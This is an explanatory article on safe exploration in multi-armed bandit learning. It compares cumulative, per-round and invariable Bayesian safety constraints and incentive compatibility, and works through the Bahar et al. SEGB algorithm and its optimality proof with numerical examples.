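# Safety in every round and incentive compatibility in multi-armed bandit learning

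## What is a bandit problem, and who bears the cost of exploring?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options and can learn how good each one is only by trying it. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several machines has to use her own coins to find out which pays best. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the field to a 1933 paper by Thompson and gives its original application as the design of "ethical" medical trials, which should produce useful data while doing as little harm as possible to the patients. News sites now use bandit algorithms to pick headlines, shops to set prices, and recommendation services to suggest films and restaurants.

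In many of these applications, each trial is done on a different person. One patient takes the unproven drug, and other patients benefit from what the doctor learns. Some researchers study how much an algorithm can still learn if it must meet a requirement for each of these people separately.

### Arms, rounds and regret

In the basic model, a planner (the algorithm, or whoever runs it) chooses one of several options, called arms, in each of T rounds, where T is called the horizon. After each choice the planner observes a reward, for example 1 if a patient recovers and 0 if not, but learns nothing about the rewards the other arms would have given. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, illustrate this with a doctor who sees the effects of the treatments she prescribes but not of those she withholds, so her decisions determine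 what data she has.

The planner exploits when it picks the arm that looks best on present information, and explores when it picks another arm to learn more. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the trade-off as a balance between staying with the option that has given the highest rewards so far and trying new ones that might give higher rewards later.

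The usual measure of success is regret, the total reward lost compared with choosing the best arm in every round. If m is the average reward of the best arm, and m₁, m₂ and so on are the average rewards of the arms the planner actually chose, then regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·m − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T).

Suppose three arms have fixed values of 5, 2 and 9, which the planner does not know. The planner tries each arm once, in that order, and then uses the best one for the rest of 1,000 rounds. Someone who knew the values from the start would collect 9,000. The planner collects 5, 2 and 9 in the first three rounds and 9 in each of the remaining 997, for a total of 8,989. The difference, 11, is the planner's regret, of which 4 comes from the first round and 7 from the second. Over a million rounds the regret would still be 11, but the average per round would fall from 0.011 to 0.000011.

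A planner that only exploits can do far worse. Suppose it expects the three arms to be worth 6, 4 and 3. It tries the first arm, which yields 5. That is less than it expected but still more than it expects from either of the others, so it never switches. It loses 4 in every round and 4,000 over the whole run. Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, uses a two-arm version of this example to show how the best arm can go untried forever.

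These two planners differ in how their regret grows. The average loss per round is R(T)/T. For the planner that never explores, regret is 4T, so the average stays at 4 however long it runs. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss shrinks towards zero and average performance approaches that of the best arm. For instance, regret equal to the square root of T means a loss of 0.1 per round over 100 rounds and 0.001 per round over a million. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) follows common usage in calling such algorithms "zero-regret". The label is a little misleading, since total regret can keep rising forever. *Deterministic Sequencing of Exploration and Exploitation for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2011) points out that all such algorithms reach the maximum average reward, but their total rewards can differ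 by an arbitrarily large amount.

### Static and noisy rewards

The three-arm example has static rewards, meaning that each arm's reward is drawn at random once, before the first round, and never changes. A single trial therefore reveals an arm's reward, and trying each arm once reveals them all. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption.

Most of the bandit literature assumes noisy rewards instead. Each arm has a fixed probability distribution, and each trial is a fresh draw from it. A drug that cures 60% of patients may not cure either of the first two who take it. The planner now wants to learn the arm's average reward, but cannot determine it exactly from any finite number of trials.

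The simplest approach is to try each arm N times and then commit to the one with the higher average. Slivkins bounds the regret in his textbook for two arms with rewards between 0 and 1. Trying the worse arm N times loses at most N. After that, each observed average is very probably within √(2 log T / N) of the truth, so if the planner commits to the worse arm, the two arms must be nearly equally good, and each later round loses at most a constant times √(log T / N). Raising N increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two roughly balance at N = T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3), and regret then grows at about the same rate, which is slower than T. With a horizon of a million rounds, this N is about 24,000, so if every round is a patient, about 24,000 people receive the worse treatment before the planner begins to use what it has learned.

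Better algorithms choose an arm less often as evidence builds that it is worse than the others. Foster and Rakhlin show that this reduces worst-case regret to about the square root of T for a fixed number of arms, and that no algorithm can improve on that rate for every problem. On a single fixed problem, regret can grow much more slowly, like the logarithm of T, and *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) counts an algorithm as solving the bandit problem if it reaches that rate.

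But exploration never quite ends when rewards are noisy. Jung and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's regret stays below T^a on every problem, for some fixed a < 1, then it must try every arm a number of times that grows at least like log T. The theorem excludes the case where the best arm already earns the maximum possible reward on average. The algorithm must keep exploring because an unlucky run of draws can make the best arm look bad, and only more trials of that arm can reveal the mistake. The number of people who get a bad arm therefore keeps rising with the horizon, though as a shrinking share of the total, whereas with static rewards it is capped by the number of arms.

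### What the planner believes

To judge whether the planner's choice was reasonable at the time, we need to describe what the planner knew. In the Bayesian version of the problem, the planner starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the arms' possible rewards before any observation. The planner updates these probabilities after each observation, and the result is called the posterior. An arm's expected reward, given some information, is the average of its possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities given that information.

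Suppose a new drug cures either 80% or 20% of patients, and the doctor considers the two equally likely. The expected cure rate is 0.5. If the first patient recovers, the doctor raises the probability that the cure rate is 80% to 0.8, because a recovery is four times as likely at that rate as at 20%. The expected cure rate for the next patient is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first patient does not recover, the same calculation gives 0.32. One recovery and one failure, in either order, return the expected cure rate to 0.5.

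Because rewards are static, the planner learns an arm's exact value the first time someone tries it. Bahar and colleagues also assume that the arms are independent, so the planner learns nothing about one arm when someone tries another. An arm's expected reward is therefore its observed value if someone has tried it, and its prior average if nobody has.

### One person per round

None of this depends on who receives the rewards. If one gambler plays all 1,000 rounds of the three-arm example, exploring is worthwhile for her, and she is ahead within three rounds. By then her rewards total 16, compared with the 15 she would have had by sticking with the first arm.

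Now suppose that a different person, called an agent in this literature, arrives in each round, uses one arm, keeps the reward and leaves for good. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) studies this setting and gives examples from route guidance, restaurant advice and medical trials. The total is still 8,989 and the regret is still 11, but the second agent received 2 when the best arm gives 9, and she has no later round in which to get the 9.

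Schiffer and Sellke (2025) write in *Geometry Meets Incentives* that a single long-lived decision maker can justify early exploration by the rewards it brings her later, but when the agents are different people, each decision has to be justified without counting those later rewards.

Suppose that, besides the new drug, the doctor has an old one known to cure 60% of patients. Giving the new drug to the first patient lowers her expected chance of recovery from 0.6 to 0.5. If she recovers, the new drug's expected cure rate rises to 0.68, and each later patient gains 0.08. If she does not, later patients take the old drug and lose nothing. The two outcomes are equally likely, so each later patient gains 0.04 on average, even if the doctor learns nothing from anyone after the first. With three later patients, the total expected gain is 0.12, which exceeds the first patient's loss of 0.1. Trying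 the new drug is therefore worthwhile for a person with a recurring illness who faces the same choice four times, with an independent chance of recovery each time. It is not worthwhile for a patient who faces the choice once, unless she is willing to accept a slightly lower chance of recovery to help strangers.

Most people, given the choice, would rather let someone else go first. Slivkins notes that this holds even for agents who look ahead somewhat, since they can skip the cost and still use the results. Jung and colleagues put a size on the advantage in a related model, where several players each choose an arm in every round. A player learning alone has regret that grows at least like log T. A free rider who watches a competent player can keep her own regret below a constant, no matter how long the game lasts. In some cases she does not even need to see the other player's rewards, only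 how often that player uses each arm. (A player with slowly growing regret must end up using the best arm nearly all the time, so the counts give the answer away.)

Regret adds up losses without regard to who suffers them. A regret of 11 may mean that two agents lost 4 and 7, or that a thousand agents lost 0.011 each. Bahar and colleagues make a similar complaint about trying every arm first and then using the best. With static rewards and enough agents, that plan is optimal for the group, but it almost certainly gives poor arms to the earliest agents. In their example, a navigation service can learn about traffic on an empty road only by sending a driver down it, and drivers care more about their own travel time than about surveying traffic.

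Regret is also measured in hindsight, so it is a poor guide to what the planner asked of each agent. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the full cost of exploration as the opportunity cost of not exploiting, which is what an agent gives up, in expectation, by not taking the arm that looks best at the time. To compute it for the three-arm example, suppose that before the first round, the first arm was equally likely to be worth 5 or 7, the second was equally likely to be worth 2 or 6, and the third was worth 9 with probability one third and 0 otherwise. The prior averages are then 6, 4 and 3.

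| Round | Best expected reward available | Expected reward of the arm used | Expected sacrifice | Reward received | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 to 1,000 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The first agent gave up nothing and was just unlucky. The third agent gave up the most, even though she received the best reward of the three. Nobody could have known that outcome when she arrived, and the planner gave her an arm that would probably yield nothing when it had one that was certain to yield 5.

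Her case raises two separate questions. The first is whether her round was good enough for her, given what the planner knew. Invariable safety addresses this by requiring every round to be at least as good in expectation as some safe option. The second, which incentive compatibility addresses, is whether she would have agreed to the round, given what she knew.

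## What does it mean for safety to hold in every round?

Researchers have used at least four standards for whether a round was good enough for the person in it, and a single decision shows how they differ. Suppose the planner has given nine people in a row a baseline arm with an average reward of 0.5. It is considering giving the tenth person another arm, with an expected reward of only 0.2, because the result might help later people. Assume for now that these are the arms' true averages, although the planner cannot be sure of the second.

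### Good performance in the limit

The weakest standard asks only that the average loss per round shrink towards zero in the long run:

R(T)/T → 0 as T → ∞.

Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, treat this as the minimum that any good algorithm should achieve.

The 0.2 arm passes easily, because giving it to the tenth person instead of the baseline loses 0.3 in reward, which adds only 0.0000003 to the average loss over a million rounds. The planner could even give the worst arm to the first thousand people, since no finite number of early rounds affects the limit. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) point out that algorithms which learn while in use may end up with an excellent policy, but nothing guarantees their performance before then, especially at the start, when they explore most.

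The early losses can be substantial. In an experiment in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), the planner offered two items at a time and learned only which one the user preferred. An algorithm with no safety constraint started at about 86% of the baseline's total reward, and its running total stayed below the required level for roughly the first 190 rounds. A constrained version never fell below the baseline's total, but its regret was 2.69 times as high.

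### A floor under the running total

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company called Zonlex that wants to test new content for its website. Zonlex needs cash for its daily operations, so it cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point along the way. Let b be the baseline's average reward, m_t the average reward of the arm used in round t, and α the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to lose. The planner must then satisfy

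m₁ + m₂ + … + m_t ≥ (1 − α) · t · b, for every t from 1 to T.

This constraint is cumulative. In the example, α is 0.1 and the first nine people have received 4.5 in total. Giving the tenth person the 0.2 arm brings the total to 4.7, which the constraint allows because the required total after ten rounds is 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 = 4.5.

Wu and colleagues call the surplus over the required total the budget. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget, and each use of the 0.2 arm takes 0.25 out of it. Five baseline rounds therefore offset one use of the 0.2 arm, so the planner could keep giving that arm to every sixth person forever. It could even have given the tenth person an arm worth nothing, since the total would still have been 4.5, which is the required total for ten rounds.

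The budget grows faster once the planner finds something better than the baseline. An arm worth 0.6 adds 0.15 per round, so giving it to three people offsets giving a fourth person nothing. This makes sense for Zonlex, which collects the revenue from all four rounds. Kazerouni and colleagues have a similar user in mind, a manager who will shut the algorithm down if it loses too much compared with the company's current strategy.

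### A floor under each round

Khezeli and Bitar apply the floor to each round separately. With the same 10% allowance, their constraint is

P(m_t ≥ (1 − α) · b) ≥ 1 − δ, for every t,

where δ is the probability of failure that the planner is willing to accept. The floor in the example is 0.45, so the planner may not use the 0.2 arm. The nine earlier rounds make no difference.

The floor is a little below the baseline because the planner needs some room to explore. In Khezeli and Bitar's model, an arm can be a mixture of treatments, and the average reward of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts. The planner could therefore give the tenth patient a blend of one sixth of the 0.2 treatment and five sixths of the baseline treatment, which has an average reward of exactly 0.45. If the floor were the full 0.5, the planner could not add any of the 0.2 treatment. Blending may suit combinations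 of drugs, but it does not work for choosing routes, since a driver has to pick a single road.

The constraint holds only with high probability because the planner estimates average rewards from noisy results, which can make a bad arm look safe. If δ is 0.05 in each of 1,000 rounds, the expected number of rounds below the floor can be as high as 50. To keep every round at or above the floor with probability at least 0.95, the planner can use a smaller δ in each round, so that the values add up to 0.05 over all 1,000 rounds.

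If every round meets the floor, the running total does too, because the total is the sum of the rounds. Khezeli and Bitar use this argument to show that their constraint, with suitable values of δ, implies the cumulative one. The reverse is not true, since the 0.2 arm passes the cumulative test but fails the per-round test. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) also describes the per-round constraint as the tighter of the two.

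### Invariable safety

Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, remove both the allowance α and the accepted probability of failure δ. In their model, the planner chooses a portfolio in each round, which is a lottery over the arms, and one arm is then drawn from it at random. Let p_i be the probability of drawing arm i, X_i the reward of that arm, and I_t everything the planner knows before round t, meaning the priors and all the rewards observed so far. A portfolio is Bayesian-safe if

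p₁ · E[X₁ | I_t] + p₂ · E[X₂ | I_t] + … + p_K · E[X_K | I_t] ≥ b,

where E[X_i | I_t] is the expected reward of arm i given that knowledge, and the K arms include the baseline. Invariable safety requires the planner to use a Bayesian-safe portfolio in every round. (Bahar and colleagues set b to zero, but note that any other number would do.)

The tenth person cannot receive the 0.2 arm for certain under this standard. The planner cannot mix it with the baseline arm either, because any such mixture has an expected reward below 0.5. It needs a third arm that it expects to be better than the baseline. Suppose it has one with an expected reward of 0.6, and let w be the weight on the 0.2 arm. The portfolio is safe if

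0.6 · (1 − w) + 0.2 · w ≥ 0.5,

which means that w can be at most 0.25. At that weight, the tenth person has a 75% chance of the 0.6 arm and a 25% chance of the 0.2 arm, and her expected reward is exactly 0.5.

The rewards of the first nine people don't count toward safety in this round, but the planner can use what it has learned. If an earlier round had revealed an arm worth 0.9, the 0.2 arm could have a weight of up to 4/7. New information can also make a portfolio unsafe. If someone tries the 0.6 arm and it turns out to be worth 0.4, the planner can no longer use it to balance the 0.2 arm.

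Bahar and colleagues allow this balancing deliberately. If every arm had to match the baseline by itself, the planner could never try an arm that looked worse at first, however good it might turn out to be. Portfolios sometimes allow the planner to try such an arm, but it has to plan carefully which arms to combine.

### How strict is each standard?

| Standard | Requirement | Can the tenth person get the 0.2 arm? |
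|---|---|---|
| Good performance in the limit | R(T)/T → 0 | Yes |
| Cumulative constraint | m₁ + … + m_t ≥ (1 − α) · t · b for every t | Yes, 4.7 against 4.5 |
| Per-round constraint with high probability | P(m_t ≥ (1 − α) · b) ≥ 1 − δ for every t | No, 0.2 against 0.45 |
| Invariable safety | Expected reward of the portfolio, given I_t, ≥ b for every t | Only in a portfolio, with a weight of at most 0.25 beside an arm worth 0.6 |

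The order from top to bottom is only approximate. A planner that always uses the baseline satisfies the last three standards, but it never satisfies the first if a better arm exists. In one experiment in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, using only the baseline was perfectly safe but led to 3.5 times as much regret as the constrained algorithm. Papers on safe bandits therefore usually require low regret as well as safety.

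The last two rows are also hard to rank, because the per-round constraint applies to the arm and invariable safety applies to the lottery. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) study a related problem where each arm has a cost as well as a reward, and they limit the lottery's expected cost in each round. They describe this as more relaxed than limiting the cost of the arm itself, and expect it to allow higher rewards. If the floor of 0.45 in our example applied to the lottery, a lottery between the 0.2 arm and the 0.6 arm could give the 0.2 arm a probability of up to 0.375. Invariable safety is stricter than such a floor, but it still allows a lottery to include an arm that Khezeli and Bitar's constraint rules out.

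The two standards also define expected reward differently. Suppose the baseline treatment cures 50% of patients, and the doctor's new drug cures either 80% or 20%, with an expected cure rate of 50%. Invariable safety allows her to give the new drug to the first patient, because its expected cure rate matches the baseline. Khezeli and Bitar's floor applies to the drug's true cure rate. That rate could be 20%, far below the floor of 45%, so a doctor who must respect the floor cannot start with this drug.

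Bahar and colleagues present invariable safety as a stronger version of the requirement in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019), where every action must be safe, but only with high probability. Invariable safety can hold with certainty because it concerns the planner's own beliefs, which the planner can check before it draws an arm. If the planner's prior is wrong, a portfolio can pass the check and still be worse for the person than the baseline.

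Papers also use the term "stage-wise" in conflicting senses. Moradipari and colleagues, Pacchiano and colleagues, and *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) use it for a constraint that each round must meet by itself. Bahar and colleagues apply it to the cumulative constraints of Wu and Kazerouni. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), it describes a two-phase algorithm that first expands the set of options it can treat as safe and then looks for the best one among them. The word "conservative" is also ambiguous, since it appears in the titles of papers on both cumulative and per-round constraints. It is safer to look at the formula, because only a cumulative constraint adds up rewards from earlier rounds.

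### Why make each round safe by itself?

The main reason to require safety in every round is that each round may involve a different person. The cumulative constraint allows the system to give the tenth person a bad arm because the previous nine received the baseline, but she gets none of their rewards. Bahar and colleagues want every agent to have a portfolio that is at least as good in expectation as the safe arm, regardless of what happens to anyone else. This spreads the expected loss from exploration over many rounds and gives each person a reason to use the system.

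Khezeli and Bitar make a similar case in medicine for their per-round floor. They quote a 2015 remark that nobody had yet used a bandit algorithm in a clinical trial, even though trials had long been the standard motivation for the theory. They suggest that a guarantee for each patient could make such use easier, because prescribing a treatment that may worsen a patient's health is unethical.

The second reason is that the planner may be liable for what it knew. Suppose again that the baseline treatment cures 50% of patients, and that the first patient to take the new drug does not recover. The doctor now expects the drug to cure only 32%. The second patient has not seen this result, so she still expects the drug to cure 50% and has no reason to prefer the baseline. Recommending the drug to her is acceptable given what she knows, but not given what the doctor knows, because the doctor expects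 the drug's cure rate to be 18 percentage points lower than the baseline's.

Much of the research on incentive compatibility depends on this kind of information asymmetry, because agents who know less than the planner may try arms they would otherwise refuse. Bahar and colleagues describe this as manipulation and consider it highly undesirable when the system could be liable for its actions or depends on people coming back. Their definition of safety therefore uses all the information the planner has.

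A stricter standard would require the planner to give each person whichever arm looks best for her at the time. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar et al.) compares this to the duty of a fiduciary, who must use all her knowledge in her client's interest. Such a planner would exploit in every round and rarely learn anything. Invariable safety only requires the planner to match the baseline, so the planner can use the difference between the best available arm and the baseline to explore.

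### What does a guarantee in expectation leave out?

The planner judges safety before it draws an arm from the portfolio. In the example, the tenth person has a one in four chance of receiving the 0.2 arm. If she receives it, the planner expects her to do much worse than she would with the baseline, and she gets no benefit from the 0.6 arm that balanced it in the calculation. When rewards are static, the planner has no reason to use a bad arm again after its first trial, but someone still has to receive it that first time. Ex-post individual rationality (EPIR), a stricter requirement from *Fiduciary Bandits*, avoids this problem by requiring every arm that might be drawn to meet the standard.

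The guarantee covers only the expected reward, so someone can end up worse off even when the lottery gives her an arm with a higher expected reward than the baseline. Suppose the baseline always yields 0.5 and a new arm yields either 0.8 or 0.3 with equal probability. The new arm's expected reward is 0.55, so the planner may give it to someone with certainty, although she has a 50% chance of ending up worse off. The planner could do this even if the bad outcome were disastrous, as long as the good outcome were good enough to keep the expected reward at or above 0.5.

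The per-round floor has the same weakness. It keeps a treatment's average effect close to the baseline's, but a treatment with a good average effect can still harm some patients. Moradipari and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that their constraint ensures that experimentation "does not cause harm to any single patient's health".

Bahar and colleagues acknowledge that other factors, such as variance, may matter too. They propose replacing each reward in the definition with a function f of the reward. If we measure rewards relative to the baseline, the condition becomes

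p₁ · E[f(X₁) | I_t] + p₂ · E[f(X₂) | I_t] + … + p_K · E[f(X_K) | I_t] ≥ 0.

For instance, f could leave gains unchanged and double losses. Relative to the baseline, the new arm gains 0.3 or loses 0.2. The average of f is then 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.05, so the arm is no longer safe by itself.

The function can also limit the probability of a bad outcome. If f is 0.05 for every acceptable outcome and −0.95 for every unacceptable one, an arm passes by itself exactly when its probability of an unacceptable outcome is at most 5%. Bahar and colleagues say that their results for an infinite horizon hold for any f that agrees with the stochastic order, which ranks one arm above another if, for every level of reward, it is at least as likely to exceed that level. However, the condition averages over the lottery, so the planner can use a good arm to balance one that is likely to end badly. The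 condition also cannot limit variance directly, because variance depends on the average reward and is not the average of a fixed function.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the outcome itself. They study problems such as choosing a drug dose, where a higher dose makes the side effects both worse on average and less predictable. If C_t is the harm that actually occurs in round t and τ is the highest acceptable level, they require

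P(C_t ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This resembles Khezeli and Bitar's formula, but the probability includes chance variation in the individual patient's outcome as well as the planner's uncertainty about the average.

The difference can be large. Suppose that a full dose causes an average harm of 1, the acceptable level τ is also 1, and the noise is no wider than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A limit on expected harm allows the full dose, even though about half of patients would suffer harm above τ if the noise is symmetric. For δ = 0.05, Dragazis and Pacchiano's sufficient condition multiplies the dose's strength by 1 + 0.5 × √(2 log 20), or about 2.22, and requires the result to be at most 1. The planner can then use only about 45% of the full strength, and up to one patient in twenty may still suffer harm above τ.

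## How can an algorithm explore if every round must be safe?

Under invariable safety, the planner can try an arm that looks worse than the baseline only in a portfolio with one that looks better. It has to choose which arms to combine and in what order, and a poor early choice can stop it from ever trying the remaining arms. In *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, Bahar and colleagues give a simple rule for making these choices and prove that, under strong assumptions, no safe algorithm does better in the long run.

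The model has K arms and a safe arm that always yields 0, so a reward is better than the safe arm's only if it is positive. Each arm's reward stays the same in every round, the arms are independent, and the planner knows their priors. An untried arm is "good" if its prior average, or mean, is above 0 and "bad" if it is below 0.

### How does a good arm balance a bad one?

Take a good arm with mean g and a bad arm with mean −h, and let w be the weight on the bad arm. The portfolio's expected reward is

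(1 − w) · g − w · h.

This falls as w rises, and it reaches exactly 0 at

w = g / (g + h).

The planner can safely put weight on the bad arm until the expected reward falls to zero. If the good arm has a mean of 2 and the bad arm a mean of −1, the highest safe weight is 2/3, since 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0. If the bad arm's mean is −2 instead, the weight falls to 1/2. The weight depends only on the means, so two arms with the same mean get the same weight even if one is much riskier.

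Bahar and colleagues illustrate the problem with four arms, here called A, B, C and D. The arms' rewards are normally distributed with means of 2, 1, −1 and −2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1.

### Why not try the good arms first?

A cautious planner might give arm A to the first person and arm B to the second. Both rounds are safe, since both arms have positive means. But if both rewards are negative, the planner knows that A and B are worse than the safe arm, and it expects the same of C and D. No combination of these arms reaches an expected reward of 0, so everyone from the third person on gets the safe arm, even if C is worth 3, and the planner can never learn anything more.

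The planner could have used the same two arms to explore further. Until someone tries A, its mean of 2 can balance a bad arm, whatever A's true value is. A planner that starts with the portfolio of A and C tries C in the first round with probability 2/3. If that happens, A is still untried, so the planner can use it again to balance D.

In the example, both good arms are negative only about 0.4% of the time, but this becomes more likely when the planner is less certain about the arms. If the standard deviation were 4 instead of 1, both would be negative about 12% of the time, and in 59% of those cases at least one of C and D would be positive. A planner that first tried only the good arms would then miss a worthwhile arm forever in about 7% of all cases. The safe weights would stay the same because the means have not changed.

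### What changes after one positive reward?

Now suppose the planner tries A and finds that it is worth 1.5. The planner can balance C with this known reward, and the highest safe weight on C is 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6. If the lottery picks A, the person gets 1.5 and the planner learns nothing new. But A is still worth 1.5, so the planner can offer the next person the same lottery.

Bahar and colleagues call each of these lotteries a Bernoulli trial. The planner needs an average of about 1.7 trials (1/0.6) to try C, and the chance that C is still untried after five is about 1%. The chance of trying D in each round is 1.5 / (1.5 + 2), or about 0.43. If C turns out to be worth 3, the planner can use C to balance D instead, which raises that chance to 0.6.

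A single positive reward, however small, is therefore enough to reveal every other arm eventually, because the planner can use it as often as it likes. An untried good arm is less dependable, since it may become unusable the first time the lottery picks it. The difficult part of the problem is the period before any positive reward has appeared, when the planner may run out of good arms.

### The best order, followed step by step

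The optimal rule is to use any good arm to try the best of the bad ones, with the highest safe weight on the bad arm. Once there are no bad arms left, the planner tries the remaining good arms by themselves. If it runs out of good arms first, it has to stop.

In the example, the planner starts with weights of 1/3 on A and 2/3 on C. We assume that each arm it tries turns out to be negative, because otherwise it could reveal everything with Bernoulli trials.

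If the lottery picks C, then A, B and D remain. The planner mixes A and D with equal weights. If D comes up, it has no bad arms left and can try A and B alone. If A comes up, it still has B, which it mixes with D, and D then has a weight of 1/3. The planner therefore goes on to try every arm with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

If the first lottery picks A instead, B, C and D remain. The planner mixes B and C with equal weights. If it draws B, it has run out of good arms and must stop. If it draws C, it mixes B and D, and tries D with probability 1/3. After starting with A, the planner therefore tries every arm with probability only 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

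Over both branches, the planner tries all four arms with probability

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/2.

Suppose it had started with B and D instead. D then has a weight of 1/3. If D comes up, the planner can mix B and C with equal weights and, if that uses up B, mix A and C with a weight of 2/3 on C. It tries everything with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6. If B comes up in the first round, the planner has only A to balance both C and D. It tries D with probability 1/2 and then C with probability 2/3, so it tries everything with probability 1/3. The total is

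1/3 × 5/6 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/2,

the same as before.

### Why does the order leave this probability unchanged?

Bahar and colleagues prove that the probability of trying every arm is the same for all policies that keep mixing a good arm with a bad one at the highest safe weight. Their proof of this result, which they call the Equivalence Lemma, is by induction on the numbers of good and bad arms. One easy case has one good arm and several bad ones. The planner has to succeed with each bad arm in turn, so the probability is the product of the separate weights, regardless of their order.

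A shorter argument also works for the general case. Suppose each arm has a light bulb whose average lifetime in hours is the size of the arm's mean (2 for A, 1 for B, 1 for C and 2 for D). The lifetimes are exponentially distributed, so a bulb that still works is as good as new. If we switch on a good arm's bulb and a bad arm's bulb together, the bad arm's bulb burns out first with probability g / (g + h), which is also the probability that the lottery picks the bad arm.

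Whenever a bulb burns out, we replace it with another from the same side. The planner tries every arm if the bad arms' bulbs run out before the good arms' bulbs do. Which side runs out first depends only on each side's total lifetime, not on the order in which we use the bulbs. In the example, each side has one bulb that lasts 2 hours on average and one that lasts 1 hour, so each side is equally likely to run out first and the planner tries every arm with probability 1/2.

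The order still matters when the planner does not get to try every arm. If the planner puts C first, it tries C with probability 5/6, which is the chance that C's bulb burns out before the good arms' bulbs run out. If it puts D first, it tries D with probability only 2/3. The possible outcomes are as follows.

| Order | C and D both tried | Only C tried | Only D tried | Neither tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
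| C first | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| D first | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Starting with C is better because the planner is less likely to run out of good arms before it has tried any bad arm, and because C is more likely than D to be positive. In the version with a standard deviation of 4, if A and B are both negative, the planner finds a positive arm 43% of the time when it starts with C, 34% when it starts with D, and never when it tries A and B alone first.

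### How do we know that the rule is optimal?

Bahar and colleagues turn the problem into a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning in which each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. Each state is the set of untried arms. The planner starts with all K arms. At each step, it chooses a safe portfolio of untried arms and removes whichever arm the lottery picks. It stops when no safe portfolio remains, either because it has tried every arm or because only bad arms are left.

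They call this a goal Markov decision process because the planner collects a reward only at the end. If at least one arm it tried is positive, it receives the highest reward among all K arms, including those it has not tried, because it could then use Bernoulli trials to reveal the rest. If every arm it tried is negative, it receives 0, the value of the safe arm. With infinitely many rounds, the time spent on Bernoulli trials does not affect the average reward, so the model can leave out that time.

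No safe algorithm can achieve a higher long-run average reward than the best expected reward in this simpler problem, because a policy in the simpler problem can copy the algorithm's choices and ignore repeated trials. The planner can reach this average by following that problem's best policy and then using Bernoulli trials if it has found a positive reward.

To find the best policy, the planner must choose the best safe portfolio in each state. A portfolio's expected final reward is a weighted average of the expected final rewards after drawing each arm. The planner can break any safe portfolio into a lottery over pairs and single arms, each of which is safe by itself. At least one of these must be at least as good as the whole portfolio, so the planner never needs to mix more than two arms. This leaves at most about K² choices in each state instead of infinitely many.

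A computer could then find the best policy by working backwards from the smallest sets of untried arms. But there are 2^K such sets, which is more than a billion with 30 arms. *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work by the same four authors, gives a running time of order 2^K · K² for this search. The optimal rule needs only a list of the bad arms sorted by their means, which takes time of order K · log K.

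The proof that the rule is optimal (Theorem 1 in the 2020 paper) assumes that the bad arms are stochastically ordered, meaning that a bad arm with a higher mean is also at least as likely to exceed any given reward. Normally distributed arms with the same variance satisfy this assumption, as do arms that give rewards of only 1 or 0.

The Equivalence Lemma shows that the planner's choice of good arm does not matter. To show that it should use the best bad arm, Bahar and colleagues compare two policies that start with bad arms adjacent in the ranking and then follow the same rule. By the lemma, the cases where both bad arms are tried contribute equally to the two policies. In the remaining cases, the good arms run out before both bad arms are tried. The policy that starts with the better arm does not do better in every one of these cases, but it does at least as well in total.

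This needs a proof because trying the better arm first also has the disadvantage of leaving only the worse arm for later. In one of the paper's examples, there is one good arm with a mean of 0.1 and two bad arms, each with a 50% chance of being worth a million. The first bad arm has a mean just below 0, so the planner can almost certainly try it. The second has a huge possible loss and an extremely low mean, so the planner can hardly ever try it. If the planner could learn one bad arm's value without trying it, it would be better off learning the second's, because it could still almost certainly try the first. The rule still starts with the first bad arm, because its much higher chance of being tried outweighs this disadvantage.

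### How long does the full algorithm take?

The complete algorithm is called SEGB, short for "Safe Exploration via GMDP and Bernoulli Trials". It works as follows:

1. Follow the optimal rule until a positive reward appears or no good arms remain.
2. If there is no positive reward, use the safe arm forever.
3. Otherwise, try any remaining good arms by themselves.
4. Use the best known arm to try each remaining bad arm, with as many Bernoulli trials as necessary.
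5. Use the best arm forever.

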